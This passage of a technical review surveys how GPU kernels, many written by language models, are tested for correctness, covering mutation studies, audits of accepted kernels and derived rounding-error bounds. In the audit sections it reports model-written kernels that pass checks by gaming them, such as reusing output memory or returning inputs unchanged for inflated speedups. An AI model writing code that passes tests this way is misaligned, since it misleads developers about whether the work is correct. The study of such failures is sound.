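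Two other faults are nearly as easy to catch at a tolerance of 10^-2. A SiLU kernel that computes x times the sigmoid of 2x, instead of x times the sigmoid of x, would fail on about 83% of standard normal elements. A leaky ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.1 instead of 0.01 would fail on about 46%. In a later experiment in Sarkar's *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), every way of choosing inputs caught these wrong-value faults every time, including one that used only regular shapes.

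A check with normally distributed inputs could miss one wrong-value fault. An RMSNorm kernel without the square root divides each row by its mean square instead of by the square root of the mean square. For standard normal rows, both values are close to 1. In a row of 65,536 elements, the resulting error is typically about 0.3%, well within a tolerance of 10^-2. On uniform numbers between −10 and 10, the default in Sarkar's generator, the mean square is about 33 and the output is too small by a factor of 5.8. The larger scale exposes this fault, and the shape of the distribution has little effect.

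Two softmax faults do depend on the shape. GPU kernels often process a row in a block whose length is a power of two and fill the unused places with a neutral value. For softmax that value is −∞, but the faulty Triton kernel uses 0. If a row contains 1, 2 and 3 and the block has four places, the extra 0 adds e^(0 − 3), or about 0.05, to a sum of 1.50, which lowers the largest output from 0.665 to 0.644. The kernel is correct when the row fills the block exactly. In Sarkar's test, it failed 13 of 30 cases with mixed shapes and none of 10 with regular shapes. Tests with a fixed shape of 256, which is a power of two, would never reveal the fault at any tolerance or number of trials.

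Sarkar's shape-dependent faults also include a matrix product that overwrites its running total instead of adding to it. But in his results, this product fails whenever the inner dimension is greater than 1, which is the case for practically every real matrix product.

*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) later compared 11 testing strategies on the same 26 kernels. Testing with five random inputs and both tolerances set to 10^-2 caught all ten faulty kernels and raised no false alarms. The researchers adapted the shapes to the collection, so this wasn't an exact repeat of a fixed-shape test. The result therefore doesn't contradict Sarkar on the softmax faults, but it makes his account of the wrong-value faults hard to maintain.

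Du and colleagues criticize Sarkar's test for rejecting correct kernels, which they report it did 107 times on their problems. However, they rebuilt the test from his paper with input magnitudes spanning six powers of ten, whereas Sarkar describes a default range of −10 to 10. Li and colleagues' adaptation of the test raised no false alarms on Sarkar's 16 correct kernels. The 107 rejections are good evidence against using very large inputs of mixed sign, but weak evidence against Sarkar's test. Du and colleagues had already made a similar mistake with the check by Zhang and colleagues, when they guessed much larger inputs than the check really used and at first blamed it for the false alarms.

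### KernelMutate's faults in model-written code

Du and colleagues mutated plain code written for the purpose. Li and colleagues instead mutated 90 CUDA kernels, each the fastest already accepted as a solution to its KernelBench problem. They changed arithmetic, thread coordination, numerical safeguards and assumptions about array layout. They applied each kind of change at most three times per kernel, which produced 1,646 mutants.

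Li and colleagues excluded 571 of these mutants, 441 because the unmodified kernel failed its comparison with the reference or couldn't be tested. This affected 22 of the 90 kernels, eight of which produced outputs that didn't match the reference. Up to five random fp32 inputs at 10^-2 killed 539 of the remaining mutants. Of the survivors, nine were equivalent to the unmodified kernel. A longer search found an input exposing each of 77 others, and 450 remained unresolved.

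Five random inputs missed 77 of the 616 mutants known to differ from the original, or 12.5%. This looks close to the 16.9% from Du and colleagues, but another 450 mutants are unresolved. If all of them were real faults, the miss rate would be 49%.

Random inputs most often missed faults in numerical safeguards. These faults remove the subtraction of the maximum in softmax, alter ε or lower the precision of a running sum. The inputs missed 10 of the 23 (43%) that Li and colleagues could classify, compared with about 11% to 12% of faults in arithmetic and thread coordination. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the ranking that Du and colleagues found in different code.

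Of the 77 exposed survivors, 69 failed on structured inputs, such as arrays with extreme magnitudes, particular sign patterns, many zeros or unusual boundary elements. Only five failed on further random inputs, two failed only in fp16, and one crashed. This supports adding structured inputs rather than drawing more random ones.

Some of the 77 may not be faults by the benchmark's standard, because in the longer search Li and colleagues compared each mutant with the unmodified kernel instead of the reference. For example, an unmodified kernel that returns 1.019 and a mutant that returns 0.981 both agree with a reference value of 1 within the tolerance, but not with each other.

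They also tested whether knowing the type of fault helps to choose an input. For each mutant, they ranked the inputs by how well they had exposed similar faults in other problems. The top three included a successful input for 46 of 75 mutants. With a general ranking that ignored the type of fault, the top three included one for 22 mutants and the top eight for 51. Many recommended inputs had never been run on the mutant, especially those from the general ranking, so missing data may explain part of the fault-specific ranking's advantage with three inputs.

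The same test inputs gave similar results on real kernels. Li and colleagues collected 838 published model-written kernels and compared them with their references at an fp32 tolerance of 10^-4. Testing with five random inputs revealed problems in 177 kernels, passed 548 and left the rest undecided. Using 32 random inputs revealed problems in 179. Four draws from each of eight varied distributions revealed problems in 289, and boundary values revealed problems in 309.

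Across all strategies, 136 of the 548 accepted kernels failed on some fp32 input. Another 362 failed only in fp16 or bf16, nearly always because they would not run in those formats, which their publishers had mostly never promised to support. The 136 probably include some correct kernels. In 95 of them, the only symptom was a finite error above the tolerance. One of these exceeded the tolerance on a large-magnitude input at 403 of 277 million outputs, by at most 2.3 × 10^-4, which could be ordinary rounding. The full suite also flagged 7 of Sarkar's 16 correct kernels, all on inputs close to overflow. By contrast, one accepted ReLU kernel returned the right output but overwrote the negative numbers in its input array, which would corrupt any later step that used the original data.

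### From miss rates to the number of faulty kernels

Inserted faults are most useful for comparing tests and finding their weak spots. If a check misses 28% of removed barriers and 9% of swapped operators, a developer knows which faults need a better test. The overall miss rate is less meaningful because it depends on the mix of faults. Arithmetic faults make up 45% of the mutants in the study by Du and colleagues, largely because arithmetic operators are common in source code. Weighting all six fault families equally would raise the check's average miss rate on the same mutants from 16.9% to 28%.

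Nobody knows the mixture of faults that models produce. Du and colleagues asked a model for 60 optimized kernels, and three were wrong. One didn't compile, one crashed when it loaded several numbers at once from a misaligned address, and one returned wrong values from a fused matrix product and normalization. The two faulty kernels that compiled fit the existing fault families, but two cases are too few to estimate the proportions well. The rules for inserting faults also change one place at a time in simple code, so they can't reproduce faults that arise when several lines interact or from advanced techniques such as loading one block of data while computing on another.

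The share of accepted kernels that are faulty can't be calculated from the miss rate alone, because it also depends on how many submitted kernels are faulty. Suppose a check misses 16.9% of faulty kernels and accepts every correct one. If 5% of submissions are faulty, about 0.9% of accepted kernels will be faulty. If half of submissions are faulty, the share rises to 14.5%. Measuring this share directly requires retesting real kernels that have passed the check.

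## Audits of kernels that had already passed

An audit retests kernels that some system has already accepted. The result depends heavily on what the auditors require of a correct kernel, and the 2026 audits differ considerably on this. Between about 4% and 71% of accepted kernels fail, depending on the audit and the way of counting.

### Ten tests on 2,638 Triton kernels

For *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Rishi Shah and Rishav Shrestha retested kernels from the training data of Dr. Kernel, a system that trains language models to write Triton code. The data contain 8,920 records, each ending with a kernel meant to replace a PyTorch module. Shah and Shrestha kept seven classes of operation, including matrix products, normalizations and reductions, which left 3,134 kernels. They then dropped 164 kernels without a recorded speedup, 51 whose operation takes no floating-point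 input, and 281 that failed because of the compiler or the test environment, leaving 2,638.

The data don't include correctness test results, so the recorded speedup also serves as the label for acceptance. Any positive value counts, even if the kernel is slower than PyTorch, so the label means little more than that Dr. Kernel's pipeline timed the kernel. One kernel has a recorded speedup even though Shah and Shrestha couldn't read its output at all. KernelBench's standard check, with both tolerances at 10^-2, rejects 166 of the 2,638 "accepted" kernels, or about 6%.

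Each kernel then went through ten tests, which Shah and Shrestha call gates. Two further gates, for gradients and hardware limits, need information that these kernels don't include. Each share below covers only the kernels to which that gate applies.

| Requirement | Kernels failing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NaN and infinities in the input appear in the same output positions as in the reference | 868 | 34.2% |
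| Correct values on varied inputs, including zeros, 10^6, 10^-6 and subnormals | 608 | 23.6% |
| Correct at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| An fp32 running total even when the inputs are fp16 | 352 | 13.8% |
| Reordering a sum changes it by no more than rounding can explain | 351 | 13.7% |
| Correct in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Flushes subnormals exactly when the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
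| Correct on an input that exposes a bad order of summation | 136 | 5.3% |
| Identical bytes in five repeated runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

In total, 1,639 kernels (62.1%) failed at least one gate, and 1,043 (39.5%) failed a check that uses no tolerance, so an overly strict threshold can't explain those failures. Of these 1,043 kernels, 868 lost or changed a non-finite value, 126 gave different results between runs, 25 returned the same memory from separate calls, 16 caused a GPU error, and 62 didn't run. Some failed in more than one way. Shah and Shrestha left the subnormal gate out of the 39.5% figure because many developers flush subnormals on purpose. Including it would raise the share to 43.7%.

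A failure that doesn't depend on any tolerance doesn't always mean the kernel is faulty. Many GPU kernels, including some of PyTorch's own, let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the last digits vary between runs. Such a kernel fails the repeated-run gate even if all its answers are as accurate as the reference.

The total therefore depends on which requirements a reader accepts:

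| Failures counted | Kernels | Share of 2,638 |
|---|---|---|
| Any gate | 1,639 | 62.1% |
| Any gate except the one for NaN and infinity | 1,132 | 42.9% |
| Any check without a tolerance | 1,043 | 39.5% |
| The same, without NaN and infinity | 229 | 8.7% |
| The same, also without differences between runs | 103 | 3.9% |

Shah and Shrestha report the first four numbers, and the last follows by subtraction. They also report that 54.7% of kernels still fail after four gates are removed. That figure is misleading because they describe those four as every gate open to an argument about tolerance, but they keep the comparison of values on varied inputs, which also uses a tolerance.

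The results may also depend on the software. When Shah and Shrestha retested 300 of the kernels with an older version of PyTorch, 68.6% of the 245 that remained after filtering failed at least one gate. The failure rate was higher in six of the seven classes of operation.

### The same kernels under the standard check

Shah and Shrestha also ran KernelBench's check at 10^-2 on all 2,638 kernels:

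| | Passes every gate | Fails at least one gate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard check accepts | 985 | 1,487 |
| Standard check rejects | 14 | 152 |

About 60% of the kernels that the standard check accepts fail at least one gate, and 39% (958 kernels) fail a check that has no tolerance. These shares are better measures of what the standard check misses than the 62.1% and 39.5%, because they don't depend on the speedup label.

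Shah and Shrestha argue that their gates are not just a stricter version of the standard check, because 1,487 kernels pass the standard check but fail a gate, while only 14 do the reverse. They claim that a merely stricter check would disagree in both directions, but it would also produce a lopsided result, since it rejects kernels that the looser check accepts and hardly ever the reverse. The effect of tightening the tolerance is better evidence for their view. With an fp32 tolerance of 10^-4, 1,263 of the 1,487 kernels still pass the standard check and fail a gate, a drop of only about 15%.

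Shah and Shrestha also ran KernelBench's original code on 1,030 of the kernels, and its results matched those of their own version of the check 98.5% of the time. This makes the rows of the table trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether the gates reject the right kernels.

The researchers traced 31 of the disputed kernels by hand, including some from every kind of failure. They judged 16 to be broken outright and 8 to have real errors that would pass under a looser tolerance. The other 7 were out of scope. The filters seem to remove only one of those seven from the final count, so some of the 1,487 are probably false alarms. The sample is too small to estimate how many, and the same people built the gates and judged the cases.

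One broken matrix multiplication kernel returns its result in the same memory on every call, which is how it achieved a recorded speedup of 4.04 times. A second call therefore overwrites the first result. A check that compares each output before making the next call won't detect this error.

Another kernel, for RMSNorm, passed the standard check at tolerances of both 10^-2 and 10^-4 but returns NaN when the inputs are 10^6. Inputs of this size don't overflow fp32, because their squares are only 10^12 and the format reaches 3.4 × 10^38. The kernel may convert its input to fp16, where 10^6 becomes infinity and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN.

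The gates also need to accept correct kernels. Shah and Shrestha tested seven that they had written themselves, and all seven passed. This is modest evidence that the gates raise few false alarms, because six of the seven had been used to set the tolerances and the gate for other shapes applied to only one. That gate also found a missing size check in one of their kernels. After they added the check to both the kernel and the reference, both rejected the bad shape, and the result changed from "fail" to "not applicable".

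### Whether a replacement must propagate NaN

Shah and Shrestha point out that the share falls from 39.5% to 8.7% without the gate for NaN and infinity.

They defend the requirement by arguing that each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module. If the module passes on a NaN and the replacement returns an ordinary number, the program behaves differently, even if someone considers the new behaviour better. They add that a NaN helps developers because it reveals an earlier error. While developing their own kernels, they found two faults this way. One was an overflowing exponential, and the other made the internal state of a 1.1-billion-parameter model grow until NaN appeared around training step 250. Kernels that replaced NaN with finite numbers would have hidden both faults.

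Training in fp16 relies on kernels preserving NaN and infinity. PyTorch's gradient scaler checks the gradients for these values and skips the update if it finds any. If a kernel turns an overflow into a finite number, the scaler may apply a bad update.

One objection to the requirement is that Shah and Shrestha test it by inserting NaN and infinities into the input, which they concede a kernel's author may never have intended to support. The gate makes no difference to a user whose data and intermediate results are all finite. A Triton kernel with a ReLU can also fail the gate without any mistake in its arithmetic, because Triton's maximum ignores NaN by default. This default may account for many of the 868 failures.

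The argument from drop-in replacement would also rule out the 1% difference from PyTorch that KernelBench deliberately allows. By allowing it, KernelBench already treats the reference as a guide to the values rather than a complete description of the required behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues drop input sets on which the reference returns NaN or infinity. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) leaves the comparison undecided in such cases, but rejects a kernel that returns NaN where the reference output is finite.

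Whether a kernel should propagate NaN depends on its use. A kernel for training should, and a benchmark that requires this should say so in the task and test for it. If the task doesn't mention it, calling 39.5% of the kernels "broken" is too strong. The 8.7% figure is not the share that fails on finite inputs, because it leaves out wrong values on varied inputs, including those from the RMSNorm kernel above. They are left out because the gate that catches them uses a tolerance.

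### A weaker result on CUDA kernels

Shah and Shrestha repeated the audit on 213 CUDA kernels from the archive of Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, an earlier system for writing kernels automatically. Each kernel is labeled as having passed the system's own correctness test. All 213 failed at least one gate, but mostly because they were written only for fp32. Without the precision gates, 43 (20.2%) still failed.

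Of these 43 kernels, 37 failed at other shapes, 9 handled subnormals differently from the reference, 4 gave different results between runs, and 1 returned wrong values. Some failed more than one gate. Without the shape gate, at most 12 kernels (under 6%) would still count as failures. KernelBench's designers wanted kernels tuned to one size, and many users wouldn't consider failure at another shape a fault.

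The listed failures include no lost NaN or infinity, which is the most common failure in the Dr. Kernel data. This suggests that the failure is related to Triton or to how those kernels were generated, and isn't typical of all machine-written kernels. The failure rate in one collection therefore can't be used to estimate the rate in another.

### New kernels on four sets of inputs

Zhang and colleagues tested newly written kernels instead of an existing collection. Seven language models each wrote five kernels for every KernelBench problem. They then ran their hardened check on each kernel, which uses the original inputs plus inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1.

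For 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed on the original inputs but failed on one of the four sets in the hardened check. Because a single bad kernel is enough to count a problem, the share of faulty kernels could be much lower.

Single operations were affected most, with 26 of 100 problems, compared with 7 of 100 short sequences and 2 of 50 whole networks. A likely reason is that layers inside a network have both positive and negative weights, so their outputs have both signs even when the original inputs are all positive. Negating the inputs therefore adds little to the test. In a single operation, the inputs go straight to the code under test.

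Most problems remained solvable under the stricter test. GPT-5.5 still had at least one correct kernel among its five attempts for 98.4% of problems, and the lowest rate among the seven models was 87.9%. The stricter test had a larger effect on reported speed. On single operations, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup over the fp32 baseline fell from 1.37 to 1.17 when Zhang and colleagues excluded kernels that failed. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged, with a reported speedup of 374 times, would by itself raise a geometric mean over 100 problems by about 6%.

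The models did worse when asked for bf16 kernels. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 99% to 84.5% on short sequences and from 96% to 82% on whole networks, even though the tolerance was ten times as loose.

Some exploits passed the tests on all four sets of inputs. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the source code of the 453 kernels that passed and still ran faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged six of them. The researchers read these six and judged two to be legitimate optimizations for a fixed shape and four to be tricks that worked only under the test conditions. There were at least four such tricks, but there may have been more, because the researchers read only the kernels that both models flagged.

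### What six acceptance checks leave out

In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues evaluated six acceptance checks by running them on 716 kernels from seven collections and then judging the same kernels with their own, more thorough procedure. To pass this procedure, a kernel had to produce correct outputs and do its main computation itself instead of calling a ready-made library, and its reported time had to cover all the work.

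All six checks compare outputs on five random inputs, and few test anything else. For the two main collections of machine-written CUDA kernels, the last column gives the share of accepted kernels whose outputs failed the stricter comparison.

| Check | Both tolerances (fp32) | Looks for library calls | Guards the timing | Wrong outputs among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 10^-2 | some, at run time | no | 8.4% |
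| KernelBench | 10^-4 | no | no | 4.1% |
| KernelGYM | 10^-2 | no | no | 9.1% |
| robust-kbench | 10^-5 | no | no | 4.0% |
| DeepReinforce | 10^-2 | no | yes | 10.1% |
| MusaCoder | 10^-2 | by scanning the source | no | 8.7% |

Li and colleagues rebuilt the last two checks from published descriptions, so the originals may behave differently.

The four checks with a tolerance of 10^-2 accept about twice the share of wrong outputs that KernelBench accepts at 10^-4. Tightening the tolerance further to 10^-5 brings almost no improvement, and tighter tolerances also lead checks to reject kernels that passed the thorough procedure. Of those 172 kernels, robust-kbench rejects 21, KernelBench 17 and KernelGYM 9.

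*KernelAudit* reports much higher overall failure rates on the same two collections, where between 56.1% and 70.8% of the accepted kernels failed the thorough procedure. Most of these failures are library calls that the audit's rules forbid, although the original tasks had no general ban on libraries. A kernel that calls NVIDIA's matrix product can return correct results, but the objection is that it doesn't deserve credit as a new kernel.

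Human reviewers allowed library calls that a kernel's author had declared, and put the share of defective kernels between 44.2% and 51.6%. One disputed kernel is a hand-written network layer that spends 99.6% of its GPU time in NVIDIA's libraries. It passed all six checks and failed the audit, but both reviewers called it clean because its author had declared in the code that it leaves the matrix products unchanged.

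The 4% to 10% range is therefore the relevant result for numerical correctness, but it provides little evidence about extreme inputs. Li and colleagues examined the 62 kernels with wrong outputs that at least one check had accepted. For these kernels, 14 of the 16 tests drew new random inputs from the problem's own generator. In 57 cases, these ordinary inputs were enough to show a relative error above 10^-5. The audit found most of these faults by comparing ordinary outputs more strictly, so a fault in a branch that ordinary inputs never enter could escape the audit as easily as it escapes the standard check.

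A relative error above 10^-5 doesn't prove that a kernel is wrong. It also occurred in 69 of the 172 kernels that passed. One of these computes tanh with a relative error of 34% at some input, but the correct value there is so close to zero that the absolute error is below 2 × 10^-7.

One of the 62 kernels passed the other tests and failed only when called repeatedly. It computes an exponential and a square root. Its first output was correct, but on the second and third calls three quarters of the elements were wrong, with relative errors of up to about 18. A check that creates a fresh copy of the kernel for every trial would miss this fault.

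The procedure left 147 of the 716 kernels undecided, and it can also miss faults. One KernelBench problem subtracts a single number from itself, so the correct answer is always zero. One candidate kernel for this problem returns a stored zero. The audit gave no verdict on it because the problem is uninformative. A human reviewer created a second copy of the kernel and found that this copy returned nothing, because only the first copy had stored the zero.

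### Faults in code that people maintain

Libraries written and maintained by people also contain faults that passed their tests, such as the 82 bugs that Vu and Tan collected. Studies of bug reports can't show whether people or models make more mistakes, because nobody knows how many kernels were correct. They also overrepresent visible failures, since a user is more likely to report a crash than a slightly wrong number. They are mainly useful for showing which conditions expose real faults.

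Of the 397 GPU bugs that Rathnasuriya and colleagues classified, 179 (45%) produced wrong results, 181 produced an error message and 37 only made the program slow. The most common cause, at about 60%, was missing or faulty support for a data type or operation.

They also built a tool, GPU-NBDetect, that varies floating-point inputs according to seven rules. It reported 226 bugs in 186 mathematical functions from four libraries, and developers confirmed 60 of them. The confirmed count is safer to rely on, though it may be too low if developers left some reports unanswered.

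One of their examples adds up what appears to be a million copies of 0.0008, which should give 800. The CPU returned 799.969 and the GPU 794.618, a difference of 5.35. This would pass the standard check with both tolerances at 10^-2, where the allowed difference is about 8.0. It would fail at 10^-4, where the allowed difference is about 0.08.

A second study suggests that numerical mistakes cause only a small share of the problems in GPU kernel libraries. In *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems*, Gao, Bi and colleagues (2026) classified 300 closed reports from seven widely used libraries, including FlashAttention and Triton. More than half concerned installing or compiling the code. In 53 reports (17.7%), an operation finished but returned wrong results. They attributed only 8 of the 300 reports to the numerical computation itself, such as unsuitable precision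 or rounding. Other causes included faulty logic (22), mismatched memory layouts (12) and wrong indices (4).

Several of the faults need conditions that the standard check never creates:

- Long inputs. An attention kernel in the xFormers library stored the number of remaining positions in a signed 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Longer inputs gave NaN, and an image program that used the kernel could produce black pictures.
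- Gradients. A FlashAttention kernel that skips parts of the attention matrix returned correct outputs, but its gradients were badly wrong. It didn't save the list of skipped parts for the backward pass, which then computed gradients as if nothing had been skipped. Comparing only the outputs would miss this.
- Repeated calls. In bitsandbytes, a library for low-precision arithmetic, a layer could reuse an index from an earlier batch and so multiply the wrong data.
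- Unequal lengths. A mask in FlashAttention was wrong only when the two input sequences had different lengths.

For these four, a tester has to change the shape, run the backward pass or call the kernel again with different data. Drawing random values from a better distribution wouldn't help with any of them.

Sometimes a kernel disagrees with its reference because the reference is wrong. In another FlashAttention report, the kernel's gradients disagreed with an fp16 reference. Gao and colleagues traced the discussion and found that the same calculation in fp32 matched the kernel, and that the discrepancy came from rounding errors in the fp16 reference. In a report about CUTLASS, NVIDIA's collection of matrix code, a matrix product with fp32 inputs differed substantially from an fp32 reference because the kernel converted its inputs to TF32. The results agreed once the reference also used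 TF32. Whether that kernel is faulty depends on the precision its users were promised, and comparing it with a TF32 reference doesn't measure the accuracy lost in the conversion.

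## Differential testing with a high-precision reference and derived error bounds

Differential testing runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares their outputs. The standard check is a simple form of it with two weaknesses. The reference may be inaccurate, which a tester can fix by computing it in higher precision. The tolerance is usually a guess, but a tester can instead derive it from how much rounding error a correct kernel could have on the given input.

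### When the reference is less accurate than the kernel

Tests of 16-bit kernels usually compare them with PyTorch running in the same 16-bit format. Shi gives an example from Liger-Kernel, a library of Triton kernels for training language models, in which PyTorch is the inaccurate one. It concerns one element of the input gradient of RMSNorm in bf16:

| Computation | Result |
|---|---|
| fp64 reference | 0.00146491 |
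| Liger's kernel, bf16 | 0.00146484 |
| PyTorch, bf16 | 0.0018158 |

Liger's result is the bf16 number closest to the correct value. PyTorch's is 24% too large, probably because PyTorch rounds intermediate results to bf16 while Liger keeps them in fp32. The two results differ by about nine times what PyTorch's `assert_close` allows by default, so the test rejects the correct kernel. With an atol of 10^-2, the test would accept Liger's result, but it would also accept a gradient of zero.

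Across Shi's experiments, the `assert_close` defaults rejected 24% of the correct Liger runs, including every 16-bit run of RMSNorm and of rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position. Du and colleagues found a similar problem in fp32, where a KernelBench reference exceeds the benchmark's own tolerance when compared with the same reference evaluated in fp64.

The fp64 format (double precision) has 53 significant binary digits, so its unit roundoff is about half a billion times smaller than that of fp32. This makes the reference's rounding error negligible in nearly all tests. The reference and the kernel must still start from the same rounded inputs. For example, 0.1 becomes 0.10009765625 in bf16, and if the reference started from 0.1 instead, the measured kernel error would include the error from rounding the input.

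High precision doesn't protect against a wrong formula in the reference. For a complicated gradient kernel, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* therefore uses a chain of references. It starts with a slow fp64 program that processes one token at a time, uses it to check a version that processes blocks of tokens, and then checks the GPU kernel.

Sometimes developers want a kernel to reproduce another implementation's rounding errors. Liger once changed its kernel for GEGLU, an activation function, to round an intermediate result where the Hugging Face implementation does. The old kernel was more accurate, but the new one produces results closer to what users of Hugging Face models expect. Testing for this match requires a reference that includes the extra rounding.

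An fp64 reference alone removes only some false alarms. Shi chose tolerances as a developer might, using normally distributed inputs of one shape, and then ran correct Liger kernels on rows with a variance or mean square close to ε. With these tolerances, 88% of the runs failed against the PyTorch reference and 63% failed against the fp64 reference. On the main test inputs, the failure rate fell only from 20% to 18%. The remaining false alarms occur because the tolerance doesn't reflect how much error a correct kernel can have on each input.

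### How much error a correct sum can have

As long as nothing overflows or underflows, each floating-point operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| ≤ u. Take a dot product of three pairs of numbers, added from left to right. The computed result is

ŝ = ((a₁b₁(1 + ε₁) + a₂b₂(1 + ε₂))(1 + δ₂) + a₃b₃(1 + ε₃))(1 + δ₃)

Here ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ come from the multiplications, and δ₂ and δ₃ from the additions. The first product ends up with three such factors and the last with two. With n pairs, no product has more than n factors, whatever the order of addition. Together, n factors can change a product by a relative amount of at most nu/(1 − nu), which is close to nu when nu is small. Adding up the possible changes gives the worst-case bound:

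|ŝ − s| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × Σ|aᵢbᵢ|

The bound depends on the sum of the absolute values, not on the size of the result. Dividing both sides by |s| gives the condition number κ from the discussion of cancellation.

The error reaches this bound only if every rounding error has the same sign and the largest possible size. Mary explains in *A New Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* why this is unlikely. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and their sum typically grows with √n instead of n.

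Numerical analysts had long used this as a rule of thumb. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, proved a rigorous version for dot products, matrix products and several other calculations. They take logarithms, which turn the product of factors into a sum, and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded independent variables is likely to stray from its mean. The factor nu/(1 − nu) becomes

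exp(λ√n·u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λ√n·u

The tester chooses λ. The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2), so a modest increase in λ makes the bound far less likely to fail. For n = 4,096 and λ = 7, the probability that it fails is below 2 in 10 million. This estimate is cautious, since λ = 1 was enough in all but one of 5,000 runs in Higham and Mary's experiments with random vectors.

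The table shows both bounds for an fp32 dot product of 4,096 pairs. In the first case, all numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the second, half of the products are negative and nearly cancel the others, leaving a result of 0.01.

| | All products positive | Products nearly cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Exact result | 1,024 | 0.01 |
| Σ\|aᵢbᵢ\| | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Typical error of a simple fp32 loop | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
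| Worst-case bound | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probabilistic bound, λ = 7 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Allowed when atol = rtol = 10^-2 | 10.25 | 0.0101 |
| Allowed when atol = rtol = 10^-4 | 0.1025 | 0.0001 |

The typical errors are for a loop that adds all the positive products first. In the second case, the tighter fixed tolerance rejects a correct kernel, while both derived bounds accept it.

In the first case, the looser fixed tolerance allows almost 400 times as much error as the probabilistic bound, so it misses a loop that drops one product, like the mutants described earlier. The probabilistic bound would catch this fault whenever the missing product is larger than 0.027, which happens about 87% of the time. But if the kernel stores its result in bf16, the final rounding can change the result by up to 4, which makes the missing product undetectable again.

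The worst-case bound is useless for long sums in low precision. For fp16 sums of more than about a thousand terms, it can't guarantee even one correct digit, although Higham and Mary measured errors of only about 1%.

They also found two kinds of input on which the probabilistic bound fails:

- Very long sums of positive numbers. In fp32, the error began to grow faster than the bound after about a million terms. The total had become so large that adding another product often left it unchanged, as when 2048 + 1 gives 2048 in fp16, so the errors mostly had the same sign. In fp16, this happens after about 10,000 terms. GPU kernels are less exposed because they split a long sum into shorter ones.
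- Constant vectors. When a loop keeps adding the same number, it makes the same rounding error each time until the total crosses a power of two.

For such inputs, a tester should use the worst-case bound. Probabilistic bounds don't always require independent rounding errors, however. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (Ipsen and Zhou, 2019) derives one bound that assumes independence and another that doesn't.

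Standard normal test data allow even tighter bounds. Higham and Mary prove in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels* that errors are much smaller than the √n bound when the data average about zero, because the running total stays small.

Some tests use a simpler rule that is easy to compute. One test in *A Contract-Grade Verifier* sets the absolute tolerance to about 4ε√N × scale, where ε is the precision of the format, N is the number of terms and scale is the size of the numbers. If a tester takes the scale from the result instead of the terms, the rule fails on the second dot product above.

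### Carrying the bound through a whole kernel

Shi's numoracle, a program described in October 2026, extends these bounds from sums to whole kernels. The tester writes a reference much like ordinary PyTorch code, but also specifies the format to which each step rounds. Liger's RMSNorm kernel, for example, sums the squares and computes the reciprocal root in fp32, scales the row and rounds it to bf16, then multiplies by the weights and rounds to bf16 again. The reference doesn't fix the order of addition or the use of fused multiply-adds, so a kernel can differ in both and still pass.

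For each intermediate value, numoracle stores the fp64 result and an estimate of how far a correct kernel could be from it. Every operation updates that estimate:

- A rounding adds an error of up to u times the value.
- An addition combines the errors of its inputs. Errors of 3 and 4 combine to 5 if they are independent (the square root of 3² + 4²), but to 7 if they come from the same rounding.
- A function multiplies the error by its slope. At x = 10, an error of 0.001 in x becomes an error of about 22 in e^x, which is about 22,026. A further allowance covers the inaccuracy of the GPU's own function.

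An error bound must account for rounding errors that several terms share. Suppose a kernel rounds 1 + 3 × 2^-9 to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by the result and adds up the products. The rounding error of 2^-9 enters the sum 4,096 times, so the total is off by exactly 8. If numoracle treated these as 4,096 independent errors, its bound would be 1.42 and it would reject a correct kernel. Because it records that they come from a single rounding, its bound is 17.1 and the kernel passes.

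Finally, numoracle compares each output with that output's bound. By default, it sets the bounds so that it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of rejecting a correct kernel in one call, under its assumptions about rounding.

A second check tests the final rounding. Suppose the exact result is 1.998 and the kernel's error before rounding is tiny. The neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1.9922 and 2, so a correct kernel returns 2. A kernel that truncates instead returns 1.9922. Its error of 0.0058 is within the usual allowance of u × 1.998 ≈ 0.0078, but the second check rejects the result because no value within that tiny error of 1.998 rounds to 1.9922.

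### How numoracle compares with fixed tolerances

Shi tested 13 operations from Liger, Unsloth (a library for fine-tuning language models) and vLLM (a library for running them). On each of two GPUs, numoracle accepted all 33,960 runs of correct kernels, including 30,000 runs of harmless variants, such as kernels with different block sizes or a different order of addition.

The table pools results from the three libraries. The first results column counts rejected runs of unmodified kernels on the main inputs. A mutant counts as killed only if the rule rejects it and accepts the correct kernel on the same input.

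| Rule | Correct runs rejected | Mutants killed (of 124) |
|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 0 of 3,600 | 116 |
| Formula proposed for AMD's aiter library | 646 of 3,600 (18%) | 83 |
| The libraries' own tolerances | 183 of 2,240 (8%) | 77 |
| atol = rtol = 10^-2 | 208 of 3,600 (6%) | 76 |
| `assert_close` defaults | 1,210 of 3,600 (34%) | 59 |

The AMD formula uses the number formats, the number of terms summed and the largest output, but not Σ|terms|. The libraries' own tolerances cover only some formats. On the inputs those tolerances cover, numoracle killed 106 mutants.

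This comparison favours numoracle in two ways. The other rules use the low-precision PyTorch reference, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of a better reference from that of a better bound. Also, 80 of the 124 mutants change only the precision or the rounding, where a tight bound helps most, and some users wouldn't consider one extra rounding a fault.

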